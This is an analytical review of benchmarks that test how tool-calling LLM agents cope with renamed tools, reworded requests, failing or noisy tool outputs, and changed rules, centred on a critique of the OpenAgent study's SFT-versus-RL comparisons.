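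*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes calls that break a tool's input rules from calls that are well formed but don't help with the task. In a pilot with one very small model, machine-checkable schemas reduced the malformed calls but not the unhelpful ones, and the model never completed a task. The pilot is too small to generalise from, but it illustrates that reducing malformed calls may not help an agent complete tasks.

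This measure also needs a clean baseline. After the paraphrase, the RL agent's error rate for the price tool was 10.6%, against 4.8% for the SFT agent, although Lv and colleagues write that RL keeps a consistently lower error rate. With the original name, the rates were about 9.9% for the RL agent and about 0.5% for the SFT agent, so renaming the tool made almost no difference to the RL agent but raised the SFT agent's rate tenfold. The RL agent probably kept making invalid price calls because a mistake that it later corrected reduced its reward only slightly.

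### Reworded requests favour the SFT agent

The SFT agent answered 78.30% of the reworded requests correctly, a retention of 95.2%. The RL agent answered 74.77%, a retention of 81.8%. Compared with the closed baseline, the SFT agent answered 35 fewer questions correctly and the RL agent 146 fewer. The RL agent had led by 9 points on that baseline, but the SFT agent led by 3.5 points after rewording. The 3.5-point lead could be due to chance, but the difference between the two agents' losses is far too large to be explained by chance.

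Lv and colleagues leave this result out of their summary of the perception level, which presents RL as the more robust method. But SFT holds up better on both tests that alter the request, this one and the one with irrelevant text.

Why this happens is unclear. The SFT agent may have learned to choose a fixed chain of calls directly from the items in a request. If a request contains a pair of coordinates and a random string, the chain for distances is usually right, however oddly the user phrases the question. The RL agent may rely more on the sentence around those items. Lv and colleagues don't test this, but they could by keeping the items and changing the question so that the usual chain gives the wrong answer.

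Renaming the argument key from `args` to `arguments` made almost no difference. Retention was 99.2% for SFT and 101.1% for RL, or six questions lost and nine gained. This was an easy test, because the instructions spell out the new format and the agent only has to copy it. The new key is also very common in tool-calling formats. The untuned model gained 22 questions with it, which may be chance or may be because `arguments` was more familiar than `args`. A key that the model had rarely seen would be more informative.

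### Renamed tools favour the RL agent

The table gives retention for the four tests on tool names. Each test changes one tool, but the scores cover all 880 questions, so the losses look smaller than they are.

| Change to the name | SFT: distance | SFT: coordinates | SFT: price | RL: distance | RL: coordinates | RL: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 99.3% | 99.2% | 81.4% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
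| Paraphrase | 99.2% | 91.7% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 100.4% | 96.0% |
| Random identifier | 73.2% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 86.7% |
| Familiar name, now forbidden | 62.7% | 69.3% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 70.4% |

The RL agent does better than the SFT agent in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. When the distance tool's name is replaced with a random identifier, the RL agent keeps 96.2% of its score and the SFT agent keeps 73.2%.

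Oddly, a small change to the price tool's name hurt the SFT agent more than a complete paraphrase did. The agent lost 135 questions when "1_" was inserted into the name, about as many as when a random identifier replaced the whole name (136), but only 33 when the name was paraphrased. After the insertion, 17.3% of the counted calls were invalid, against 4.8% after the paraphrase. The difference may come from a habit learned in training. A language model writes a name piece by piece, and the SFT agent has learned to write `adult` after `get_`. The name with "1_" still starts with `get_`, so it is more likely to trigger that habit than a name that starts with `fetch_`.

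This explanation can't be complete, because `calculate_the_distance_by_coords` and `search_for_map_coordinates` also start like the originals and did almost no harm. Perhaps a stray digit is harder to copy than "the" or "for", which fit the phrase. With only one bad result out of three, it is unclear whether the digit or the price tool caused it. Putting "the" into the price tool's name and "1" into the distance tool's would help to settle this.

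In the earlier transcript, an SFT agent kept calling `search_map_coordinates` after the tool was renamed. But over the whole test, the SFT agent got only six fewer questions right with that change, and fewer than 1% of the counted calls were invalid.

### How far the evidence supports "symbolic anchoring"

Lv and colleagues' explanation for these results is that an agent trained with SFT ties its behaviour to memorised tool names (symbolic anchoring), while one trained with RL works from the descriptions (semantic grounding).

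The best evidence for anchoring comes from comparing three versions of the price tool. The SFT agent scores 78.52% when only `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` is available, and 82.16% when the old tool is also available and still works. The score falls to 40.80% when the old tool is still listed but its description rules out ticket prices. The agent is evidently able to use the right tool but tends to pick the one with the familiar name, despite its description.

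(That last fall amounts to 365 questions compared with the closed baseline, more than the estimated 300 price questions in the test set. Either the test set contains more of them, in which case the earlier estimate of a 39-point loss per price question under the new discount is too high, or the trap also disrupts questions that have nothing to do with prices.)

The evidence for grounding is weaker for the RL agent. It scores 87.73%, 88.52% and 64.32% on the same three versions, so the forbidden tool lowers its score by about 24 points. Its retention on the price trap is 70.4%, almost the same as the untuned model's 70.2%, although the untuned model's low baseline makes that figure imprecise. If RL had taught the agent to read descriptions, it should have done better than the untuned model.

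The RL agent's failures also look different from the SFT agent's. In the coordinates trap, it rarely called the forbidden tool (0.14%, presumably of all calls, against 7.62% for the SFT agent), but it still lost 157 questions. It made 2.45 calls per question instead of its usual 2.68. A preference for familiar names doesn't explain this, because the agent apparently avoided the old tool but often failed to use the new one, which it had used well when the old name was absent.

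One of the printed failures doesn't fit either. According to its new description, the distance tool returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. The agent had read this description, since it repeated it, but it still passed the coordinates of the two cities to the tool and gave the result, 300.0, as the distance between two unrelated places.

The changes over training contradict the paper more directly. Lv and colleagues write that SFT's anchoring "degrades as fitting increases", but on the price trap, the SFT agent's retention rose from 32.2% after 200 steps to 49.6% after 800. The RL agent's retention fell from 82.3% after 80 steps to 70.4% after 280.

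So the results support the narrower claim that this SFT agent depends heavily on the tool names it trained on, and this RL agent less so. They don't show that the RL agent works from meaning in general, because it copes worse with rewording, which is the other main test of whether an agent understands what it reads.

Other studies confirm that agents trained with RL still depend on their training interface. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) trained small models to call functions with GRPO, the algorithm that OpenAgent uses. Interface changes not seen in training reduced a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. To counter this, they replaced every tool name with a neutral label such as `function_01`, both in training and in use. They also showed the model each task under two interfaces and penalised it for not choosing equivalent tools in both. This recovered 10.5%.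 They argue that training on many interfaces alone is less effective because a model can learn each variant separately.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, used RL to train agents on simulated household tasks and then changed the tools. A mild change renamed tools, for example from `Go` to `NavigateTo`. A stronger one also merged 13 tools into five, so that moving to a drawer became one option of a tool called `ReceptacleControl`. Agents trained with one-line tool descriptions and no further help did well on the original tools, but their performance dropped sharply under the stronger change. Agents trained with more information, including a list at every step of the tools they could use, adapted much better. How well an agent copes with new tools therefore depends on the information it gets during training as well as the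 training method.

Familiarity can also come from pretraining. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports RoTBench results for Llama3.1-8B, a small model with no special training on the benchmark's tools. Its accuracy fell from 58.1% to 31.9% when the tool names were meaningless, but only to 48.6% when real names were swapped between tools. The paper attributes the smaller drop to swapped names still looking like ordinary tool names. OpenAgent's trained agents show the opposite pattern, performing worse with misleading names than with random ones. This may be because training on a fixed set of tools makes those tools' names more influential.

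### Separating format errors from misunderstanding

An agent may understand a request, choose the right tool and still score zero because the scoring program can't parse its output. This happens constantly in tests of call formats.

The most widely used public test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. Its fourth version covers format sensitivity as well as web search and memory, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two modes for running BFCL. In prompt mode, testers write the tool descriptions into the prompt and extract the calls from the model's text. In native mode, the server that runs the model does both. A test with a renamed key makes most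 sense in prompt mode, because the server handles the format in native mode.

*Notation Matters* (2026) uses prompt mode to run about 2,040 BFCL tasks with the tool descriptions and calls in other notations. Its strict parser treats the model's entire response as the call. In multi-turn tasks, only the descriptions could change, because BFCL's scorer accepts only Python-style calls there. Scores from such a test depend on the parser's flexibility as well as the model's.

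*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) illustrates how much the parser can affect scores. It compares models on ordinary benchmark questions under several output formats. When asked for JSON, Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs with a code-block marker. The parser could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. That score is almost no evidence of whether Phi-4 knew the answers. By contrast, the choice of format barely affected Qwen-2.5-72B. Across all combinations of model, task and format, accuracy and the share of readable outputs had a correlation of 0.825.

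Format can also inflate a score. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) tests whether written advice that improves models' BFCL results does so by teaching a procedure or merely by mentioning the key that the scorer requires. It compares the full advice with a version that omits all mention of format, and with a single 14-word sentence telling the model to use the key "name". A control sentence recommends the key "function" instead. The same design would suit tests of trained agents. If one sentence about format restores a lost score, the agent still understood the task.

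Reporting the share of readable outputs next to accuracy would remove much of the confusion. It would also help to include tests that put the format instruction in the tool's documentation. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) contains 750 such cases, with rules such as "a value must not contain punctuation" inside a parameter's description. An agent that skims the description will break the rule even if it picks the right tool.

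### When the documentation is wrong

In OpenAgent's perception tests, the tool list is always accurate, so an agent that reads it carefully gets the call right first time. Real documentation is often out of date. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in ToolBench-X, a June 2026 benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. The paper uses the term "specification drift" for cases where a tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name or a value comes in a different unit. The agent has to work out the change from how the tool behaves.

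Twelve models solved 42% of these tasks on average. GPT-5.4, since superseded, did best with 52%, and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst with 29%. When only the form of the output varied, for example by an added unit or an extra layer of nesting, the models solved 58% on average.

Tian and colleagues don't report how the models did on the same drift tasks with accurate documentation, so these scores are not retention figures. On a sample of 200 tasks covering all five fault types, accuracy was 35 to 50 points higher with clean tools. Scores for different fault types are also hard to compare, because they assigned each type only to tasks that suited it, and the drift tasks may simply be harder than the others.

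Specification drift is only partly a test of perception. An agent can make its first mistake because it read the documentation closely, and it then needs feedback to recover. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests perception more directly by adding outdated examples, with old field names, to the description of a tool that still works as before, so the agent has to decide which part of the text to believe.

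### Rewordings that change the task

Lv and colleagues' instructions for rewording requests allow "implicit references" and "omitted entities". If the rewriting model leaves out a place's name, nobody can answer the question, and it belongs with the impossible tasks at the internalisation level. Lv and colleagues had people check the requests they made impossible on purpose, but describe no such check for the others. The SFT agent still answered 78.30% of the reworded requests correctly, so most must have remained solvable. Some of the rest may not have been, and the RL agent's loss of 146 questions could include some of these.

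In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded BFCL requests and added tools similar to the right one. They also found serious weaknesses in existing evaluation methods. A scorer has to recognise correct calls even after the request is reworded. If a user asks about a city by its nickname, for instance, a scorer that accepts only the official name may reject a correct call.

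Tian and colleagues checked the altered tasks in ToolBench-X thoroughly. They ran a known solution on each one, and 108 of 1,250 candidates failed. They also searched prompts, tool descriptions and error messages for the answer, and ruled out or sent back more candidates as a result. People then reviewed the tasks, and in a sample of 100, the automatic scoring agreed with human judgement 97 times.

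### New names that give away the old meaning

If a tool's new name still reveals what the tool does, renaming it doesn't test whether the agent reads the description. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite data, replaces only the first word of each name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. The paper presents this as a check that agents understand what tools do, but an agent could guess correctly from the new name without reading the description. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has a stricter rule. It renames a currency tool `fx_historical_lookup` and rejects `get_currency_rate`, because "currency" and "rate" also appear in the original name.

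After tools are renamed, their old names can remain elsewhere in the prompt. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) replaced all the tool names in one benchmark with meaningless ones and also masked 3,220 mentions of the old names in the documentation, but some brand names may have remained.

Removing every clue can make the test unfairly hard. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced tool names with labels such as `func_7`. Performance dropped by about 3% on a collection with detailed descriptions, but fell almost to zero on two collections with generic ones. Agents had too little information to tell the tools apart in those two collections, so their failure is weak evidence of whether they read the descriptions.

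OpenAgent's random identifiers avoid that problem because every tool has a distinct description, but the test has two others. Lv and colleagues change only one of the twelve names at a time, so an agent can find the right tool by elimination. They also leave the tool's description as it was in training. `Tool_r6t7` still carries the text about calculating the discounted adult ticket price, and an agent could have memorised that sentence just as it memorised the name. The RL agent's 96.2% with a random name for the distance tool could therefore come from recognising a familiar description. To rule out both explanations, testers would have to rename all twelve tools together and reword their descriptions.

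## Testing interaction with errors, empty results and corrective feedback

After its first call, an agent should choose its actions based partly on what its tools return. An interaction test lets the agent make a call and then changes the result, for instance by replacing a returned distance with an error message. If the agent takes the same next action whatever the result, it is replaying a memorised sequence.

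An agent can change its next action after an error and still respond wrongly, so testers have to decide in advance which response each altered task requires. If the fault is temporary, or the message explains how to correct the call, the agent should try the tool again. If the tool is permanently unavailable and another one supplies the same information, it should switch. If there is no alternative, it should stop and tell the user.

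### OpenAgent's interaction tests

Lv and colleagues have five tests at this level. The mildest one changes the format of a result. The coordinate lookup normally returns `{"location": "116.350646,40.222574"}`, and the test changes this to `{location is 116.350646,40.222574}`. The SFT agent retained 99.9% of its closed baseline and the RL agent 99.0%. Lv and colleagues also mention Markdown tables and raw text logs, which should be harder to read, but this is the only example they print.

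In the other four tests, a tool fails. In two of them the agent gets no advice: the tool returns either the error "This tool is unavailable now" or an empty value with no warning. A substitute is on the tool list, but the agent has to think of using it. In the other two, the error message contains the solution. It either names the substitute or gives a corrected value for one of the tool's arguments. Lv and colleagues ran each of the four tests separately on the distance tool, the coordinate lookup and the adult price tool. (It is unclear what they corrected for the coordinate lookup, whose only argument is a place's name.)

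### Two reactions to one error message

The distance tool takes two pairs of coordinates and a number called "mode", identified in the tool descriptions only as a "verification code". In the two transcripts described earlier, where the mode setting was changed, only the RL agent responded correctly, by repeating its call with the new value.

The SFT agent also reported the new value correctly, but took it to mean that the second point was now the main one. It then ran a telephone lookup, which returned only a place name. That did not help it measure the distance between the two points, whose coordinates it already had.

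Lv and colleagues present this as an agent ignoring an observation. They explain such failures by proposing that SFT agents take every observation as confirmation that the last call worked and continue their planned sequence. This transcript doesn't fit that explanation well, because the agent noticed the error and wrote about it. Its mistake was to invent a meaning for the number 3. Another transcript fits even less well. Its caption describes an SFT agent that "hallucinates intermediate steps", but the agent calls the suggested substitute and gives the same answer as the RL agent. The scores are better evidence than these transcripts that SFT agents seldom follow advice.

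### Results for the price tool

The table gives each agent's retention when the adult price tool fails.

| What the price tool returns | Untuned model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty value | 61.6% | 55.7% | 54.7% |
| An error | 70.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| An error that names a substitute | 79.1% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| An error that gives a corrected value | 98.4% | 68.1% | 100.0% |

The two trained agents do equally badly when the tool returns an empty value, but when the message names a substitute, the RL agent retains 96.9% of its score and the SFT agent 59.4%. The RL agent's small loss appears unrelated to the failure, because it scored 88.52% both when the price tool failed and recommended the substitute and in a control run where the substitute was on the list and nothing failed.

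The RL agent evidently uses feedback that contains an instruction, but it does much worse when it has to infer that another tool might help. It got only 38 more questions right with an explicit error than with an empty value, and the SFT agent did no better with the error. Some of the RL agent's advantage may also come from the errors it encountered in training.

Lv and colleagues write that both agents became less able to cope with empty values as training went on, which is true of the distance tool but not of the price tool. Between the first and last checkpoints, retention with the distance tool fell from 88.6% to 70.2% for SFT and from 91.4% to 75.7% for RL. With the price tool, it rose from 46.4% to 55.7% for SFT and from 48.6% to 54.7% for RL.

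### The exploration score

Accuracy depends on everything the agent does after the failure, so Lv and colleagues also report a score for how quickly it abandons a call that doesn't work. They call it the active exploration score:

AES = exp(−(n − 1)),

where n is the number of invalid attempts. An agent that changes course after one failed call scores 1. After two failed calls it scores 0.37, and after three 0.14.

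This formula can't have produced the published averages. When the distance tool required a corrected value, the SFT agent's average was 0.0000. A question contributes that little only if the agent makes at least 11 failed calls on it, and this agent averaged 2.89 calls of any kind per question. Even if every call in the entire test had gone to the failing tool, on the roughly 320 questions that need a distance, the agent would have made about eight failed calls per question, and the average would still be about 0.001. An uneven spread of calls across those questions would only raise it.

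The SFT transcript above shows the same problem. The agent made one failed call and then looked up a telephone number. If it never returned to the distance tool, the formula gives it a perfect score. The formula also doesn't work for an agent that avoids the failing tool from the start, as the RL agent does in one transcript, because n = 0 gives a score of 2.72.

Lv and colleagues must therefore have used a rule they don't state, most likely that an agent scores zero if it never makes the corrected call or tries the substitute. The published scores support this. For example, two immediate successes and 318 zeros would give 2/320, which rounds to the published score of 0.0063.

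On that reading, the score is roughly the share of affected questions on which the agent adapts promptly, and this changes how the training methods compare. When the message named a substitute for the coordinate lookup, the untuned model scored 1.00, the RL agent 0.99 and the SFT agent 0.32. With the distance tool, the scores were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.12. The untuned model already followed nearly all such suggestions, so RL mostly preserved an ability that SFT damaged. When the price tool returned an error without advice, the untuned model scored 0.58 and the fully trained RL agent 0.15, so RL seems to have done damage there as well.

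The number of questions that depend on each tool can also be estimated from the decimals in the scores. In the tests with errors, the price scores are consistent with a total of 370 questions, or 42% of the test set, although the dataset's description classes only 34.1% of questions as price-related. An RL agent that failed all 370 and did as well as before on the rest would retain 54.0% of its baseline score. With empty values, the agent retained 54.7%, so it must have failed almost every question that needed the price tool.

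In the table, the SFT agent seems to cope better with a corrected value (68.1% retention) than with a suggested substitute (59.4%), yet its exploration score was lower with the corrected value (0.04 versus 0.19). The same arithmetic explains this discrepancy. The corrected-value scores for the price tool fit a total of 270 questions instead of 370, and with fewer questions affected, retention stays higher even if the agent fails nearly all of them.

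### Following the advice and still failing

The RL agent did badly in one test where the distance tool returned exact instructions to supply a corrected value. Its accuracy on this test fell from 78.52% after 160 training steps to 67.50% after 240, although its closed baseline rose from 81.82% to 91.48%. By the end of training, its accuracy had recovered only slightly, to 68.52%, which is a retention of 75.0%.

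Over the same 80 steps, its exploration score rose from 0.997 to 1.000. If the score measures what it appears to, the agent resent the call with the corrected value every time and went wrong at some later point. It made about as many calls per question as before (3.20, down from 3.25), so it wasn't just giving up earlier.

Lv and colleagues don't discuss this result, and their published figures don't show its cause. Reading a sample of the roughly 200 lost questions would probably show it. The result affects one of six combinations of tool and advice, so it doesn't overturn the finding that this RL agent follows instructions in error messages. But the exploration score can't stand in for accuracy, since an agent can score perfectly on the next action and still lose a quarter of its correct answers.

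### Noise taken from logs and tuned to do damage

The messages in OpenAgent are short and always true. An agent that obeyed any text returned by a tool would do well on both tests with advice, but could be badly misled elsewhere. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of observations, including some that an agent should disregard.

The ten kinds of problem come from logs of people using agents, where manual annotation and frequency counts showed them to be both common and serious. Five concern the user, such as vague or contradictory requests, and five concern tools. For example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a booking allows, and the tool would normally report an economy ticket with one bag. The altered tool might return a server error, omit some of the fields, surround the answer with irrelevant data, or report a first-class ticket with three bags.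 It might also give the right number but add a note that passengers on similar routes "can often bring extra baggage without fees".

A language model writes the noise. Wang and colleagues keep this generator's weights fixed and improve only its instructions, θ, by testing the results on a strong reference agent, OpenAI's o3:

θ* = the θ that maximises the reference agent's loss of performance, provided that the task stays solvable.

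They then freeze the instructions and use them for every model, so all agents face noise from the same source. The kinds of noise are realistic, but the examples are chosen to hurt performance, so the drops in score don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Tuning the noise against o3 could have put it at an unfair disadvantage, but it retained 81% of its score under tool noise on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which was more than most models did.

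The solvability condition is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues state it as a yes-or-no test but don't describe how they carry it out. If a tool reports three bags when the booking allows one, the agent can discover the error only by asking again or checking another source, and the printed example doesn't include another source. An agent that passes on the wrong number may therefore have acted reasonably.

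### Requiring every step to be valid

An agent can also reach the right answer by luck after being misled. To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues define success as

success = (every step is valid) × (the final result is correct),

where each factor is 1 or 0. A step is invalid if the noise has led the agent away from the task. An agent that believes the note about free baggage, and happens to give the right number anyway, scores zero.

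The rule seems too strict for this level. An agent that follows a misleading note for one call, then notices and corrects the mistake, also scores zero, although an interaction test is supposed to reward that recovery. It would be more informative to report separately the runs that never went wrong, those that went wrong and recovered, and those that failed.

GPT-5.2, since superseded, scored 0.81 on τ²-bench without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise, averaged over four attempts at each task. Wang and colleagues don't state whether these scores include the condition on every step. Tool noise lowered the score of every model they tested on this benchmark more than user noise did. They suggest that a model can often repair a badly worded request from its general knowledge of language, but has no other source for a fact that a tool fails to supply.

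Outright failures were usually the worst kind of tool noise. On delivery tasks, failures cut GPT-5.2's score from 62.1% to 28.7%, while misleading notes cut it only to 59.4%. Noise in the middle of a task hurt most models more than noise at the beginning or end, perhaps because by then the agent has formed a picture of the situation and fits new information into it.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models which reason at length are no more robust than others, and often less so. They describe such models treating noise as meaningful and building an elaborate argument around it, much as OpenAgent's SFT agent did with mode 3. But in their main table, six of the eight models listed both with and without extended reasoning retained more of their τ²-bench score under tool noise when reasoning was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, retained 78% with reasoning and 68% without.

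The detailed figures may contain errors. GPT-5.2's clean score on delivery tasks is 51.0% in one appendix table and 62.1% in another. In a table of search results, three models, including the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, have identical scores in all six columns, which looks like a copying error. The broad result, that faulty tool outputs substantially lower most models' scores, doesn't depend on any one of these figures.

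### Why random failures confuse luck with skill

Many robustness tests make tools fail at random. If each call independently fails 40% of the time, an agent that repeats every failed call without reading the error will succeed within two attempts 84% of the time and within three attempts 94% of the time. This agent looks robust, but it would just as readily repeat a call that can never succeed. An agent that sensibly switches to a substitute may find that the substitute also fails by chance.

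*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting before each episode which kind of recovery is possible. The software, developed at Amazon, sits between the agent and an existing benchmark's tools and assigns each episode to one of three types.

| Type of episode | What is blocked throughout | Right response | Scored in the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing | Try the original tool again | Yes |
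| Switch | One of two or more equivalent routes | Use another route | Yes |
| Impossible | Every route | Stop and refer the problem to a person | No |

No fixed habit works in every episode. An agent that always repeats the same call fails the switch episodes, and one that gives up at the first error fails both kinds of solvable episode. In an example of giving up from Chen and colleagues, an untrained model had completed two of a customer's three requests when a tool reported a missing field, and it handed the customer to a human agent. In the paired run, a trained model received a "too many requests" error, repeated the call at once and completed all three requests. The errors were different, so the runs illustrate the behaviours but are not a fair comparison of the models.

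The design determines whether a route exists, but chance still affects how hard that route is to use. Tools that aren't blocked return a clean response only 60% of the time, with at most five random failures per episode and at most two in a row from the same tool. Chen and colleagues don't give separate scores for retry and switch episodes in their main results, so readers can't tell which type a model scores lower on.

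The benchmark's standard for a good response conflicts with OpenAgent's. Chen and colleagues instruct their agents to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. An agent that followed this instruction in OpenAgent, where the fault persists, would get an exploration score of at most 0.37. Neither rule is right in general, because "This tool is unavailable now" could describe a fault lasting two seconds or two weeks, and the agent cannot tell which without trying again.

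Retrying is also safer in this simulation than in practice. When a tool in Bench2Robust returns an error, it has done nothing, so a second call can't duplicate an action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out requests that fail after taking partial effect. With a real payment service, a call that times out may already have charged the customer, so the agent should check before retrying.

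### How much the models lose

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, covering customer service and BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set when tools failed. The largest drop was 46.7 points, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the smallest model, which went from 71.9% to 25.2% on one set of retail tasks. Stronger models' scores also fell. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 91.2% of telecom tasks with working tools and 71.1% with failing ones.

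The only exception was a rise of 6 points, or three tasks, on a set of 50, which is probably chance. Some of the falls may also be chance, since several are smaller than the 5 to 7 points of noise that Chen and colleagues estimate for the smallest sets.

They also describe the failure rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate for real services. With milder settings, the small model lost much less. On retail tasks it had not trained on, it scored about 64% with working tools, 53.2% when 5% of calls went wrong, and 21.6% when 40% did. The evidence that failures lower scores is therefore strong, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the failure rate the testers chose.

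### Telling an agent how to recover, and training it to

Having measured the loss, Chen and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it. One is a block of text in the agent's instructions, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists substitutes for each tool and gives rules for recovery, such as checking that a substitute has returned every field the task needs. It also gives the estimated chance that an episode will still succeed after a particular error from a particular tool:

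estimated chance = α / (α + β),

where α grows with each episode that recovered from that error and β with each one that didn't. The agent can use these figures to decide whether to retry or switch. Its weights stay the same.

The other is RL on episodes of all three types. The model has the memory in its instructions during this training, because an untrained model usually recovers too seldom without it for RL to have successes to reward. Chen and colleagues then test the model with and without the memory. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 402 retail tasks kept out of training.

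| Agent | Working tools | Failing tools | Failing tools, extra substitutes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| RL, memory removed | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| RL, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the original set of tools, the memory added 16.8 points without any training. After RL, a gain of 6.3 points remained when the memory was removed, and RL and the memory together added 20.7 points. Scores with working tools did not change noticeably, so a developer who tested only with working tools would have seen no difference between the four agents.

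Most of the memory's benefit came from its simplest part, the list of substitutes and the rules for recovery. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 retail tasks, these raised the score by 10.5 points, while the estimated chances alone raised it by 1.7. Much of the apparent inability to recover was therefore due to a lack of guidance. Similarly, OpenAgent's RL agent ignored a substitute tool until an error message named it, then used it immediately.

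The full gain of 16.8 points also depends on knowing whether each task succeeded, which a deployed agent often doesn't find out. The memory's estimates are updated after each episode with the success or failure recorded by the benchmark. On the larger set of tasks, most of the benefit remained without these updates. The agent scored 23.2% without the memory, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updated ones.

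The memory helped most with obvious errors, adding 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and unreadable replies. For replies that looked normal but contained a wrong fact, it lowered the score by 4.6 points, and RL on top of the memory added 10.5 points. Guidance on what to do after an error is little use to an agent that hasn't noticed the error, which was also the problem with OpenAgent's empty values.

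RL did not always improve recovery. Chen and colleagues also trained the model with ordinary SFT and ordinary GRPO, and both versions scored within a point of the untrained model when tools failed. Their scores with working tools hardly changed either, so this training may have had little effect of any kind. The result is still a reason not to attribute the RL agent's success in OpenAgent to RL alone, since the training there also included some errors.

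The learned part of the recovery carried over only weakly to new settings. The model trained on retail tasks, tested without the memory, gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL, or three tasks out of 200. Each trained model comes from a single training run, as in OpenAgent, so even the 6.3-point gain on retail tasks could be different with another seed.

Impossible episodes appear only in training. The underlying benchmarks award points for completing a task, so an agent gets no points for correctly stopping, and Chen and colleagues chose not to add a reward for stopping in case the agent learned to give up too soon. In their main training run, the agent referred the problem to a person in 23.7% of episodes before it had encountered impossible tasks and 33.3% afterwards. They don't treat this rise as evidence that it stopped at the right times, because the figure doesn't distinguish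 justified referrals from premature ones. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can keep going when there is a way to complete the task, but not whether it refuses impossible tasks.

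## Testing reasoning from changed, stated and hidden rules

An agent can read its tool list correctly, recover from every error and still fail because it applies the wrong rule. Lv and colleagues test for this at their third level, reasoning, by changing a rule and stating the new version in the tool descriptions. Researchers also use the term "rule-based reasoning" for at least two other abilities, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

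| Ability | Where the rule is | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a changed rule | In the prompt, but different from the rule in training | A discount factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | The agent calculates with the old factor |
| Obeying a policy | In a written document that the agent has while it works | An airline's ban on refunding certain tickets | The agent refunds the ticket because the customer insists |
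| Discovering a rule | Nowhere in writing | A puzzle game without instructions | The agent keeps trying moves without working out what they do |

### Counterfactual tasks

The method for testing changed rules is older than most work on tool-using agents. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that language models did well and changed one assumption behind each, while keeping the procedure for solving it the same. For example, anyone who understands carrying can add in both base 10 and base 9. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry, then 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 with 1 to carry, so the answer is 100.

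GPT-4, then the strongest model, was almost perfect at ordinary addition but much worse at addition in base 9. Wu and colleagues found similar drops on other tasks, including programming in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

A drop like this has at least two possible causes. The model may know only the familiar version of the procedure, or it may not have understood the new assumption. Wu and colleagues therefore added simpler control questions about the assumption itself. For example, one could ask which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). A model that passes the control but fails the sum has understood the change but can't apply it when adding. Even then, the drop doesn't prove that the model was reciting, since people also make more mistakes in base 9.

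### A new discount factor

OpenAgent's first reasoning test has the same design but no control question. One run changes the adult discount factor from 0.5 to 0.1, and another changes the child factor from 0.2 to 0.1. The tool descriptions give the new factor.

Over all 880 questions, the SFT agent retained 83.7% of its closed baseline with the new adult factor (118 fewer correct answers) and 93.0% with the new child factor (51 fewer). The RL agent scored 101.0% and 101.4% of its own closed baseline, respectively.

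The SFT agent's losses also make the RL agent's result more convincing. If the SFT agent lost 118 questions because of the new adult factor, presumably at least that many depend on it. The RL agent could not have kept its score without using the new factor on most of them.

The SFT agent's scores at successive checkpoints are further evidence that it memorised the old factor. Between 200 and 800 training steps, its baseline score rose from 65.57% to 82.27%, but its score with the new adult factor fell from 72.84% to 68.86%.

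The old factor of 0.5 may also explain the wrong answer of 94 in the ticket-price transcript described earlier, as Lv and colleagues believe. Dividing by the child factor would give 94, but so would halving the right answer, 188.

This is a fairly easy test of reasoning. Both runs use a factor of 0.1, so the agent only has to move the decimal point, and the new rule has the same form as the old one. A factor of 0.35 would make the arithmetic harder. A new kind of rule, such as a fixed reduction for groups, would test whether the agent can do more than put a different number into a familiar formula.

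### Shortcuts and average chain length

The second test adds a tool that does the work of two. With `get_tel_by_name`, for example, the agent can find the phone number of "jzqkxdvp" in one call instead of two. Lv and colleagues measure the saving by the average tool chain length:

ATCL = number of tool calls / number of tasks,

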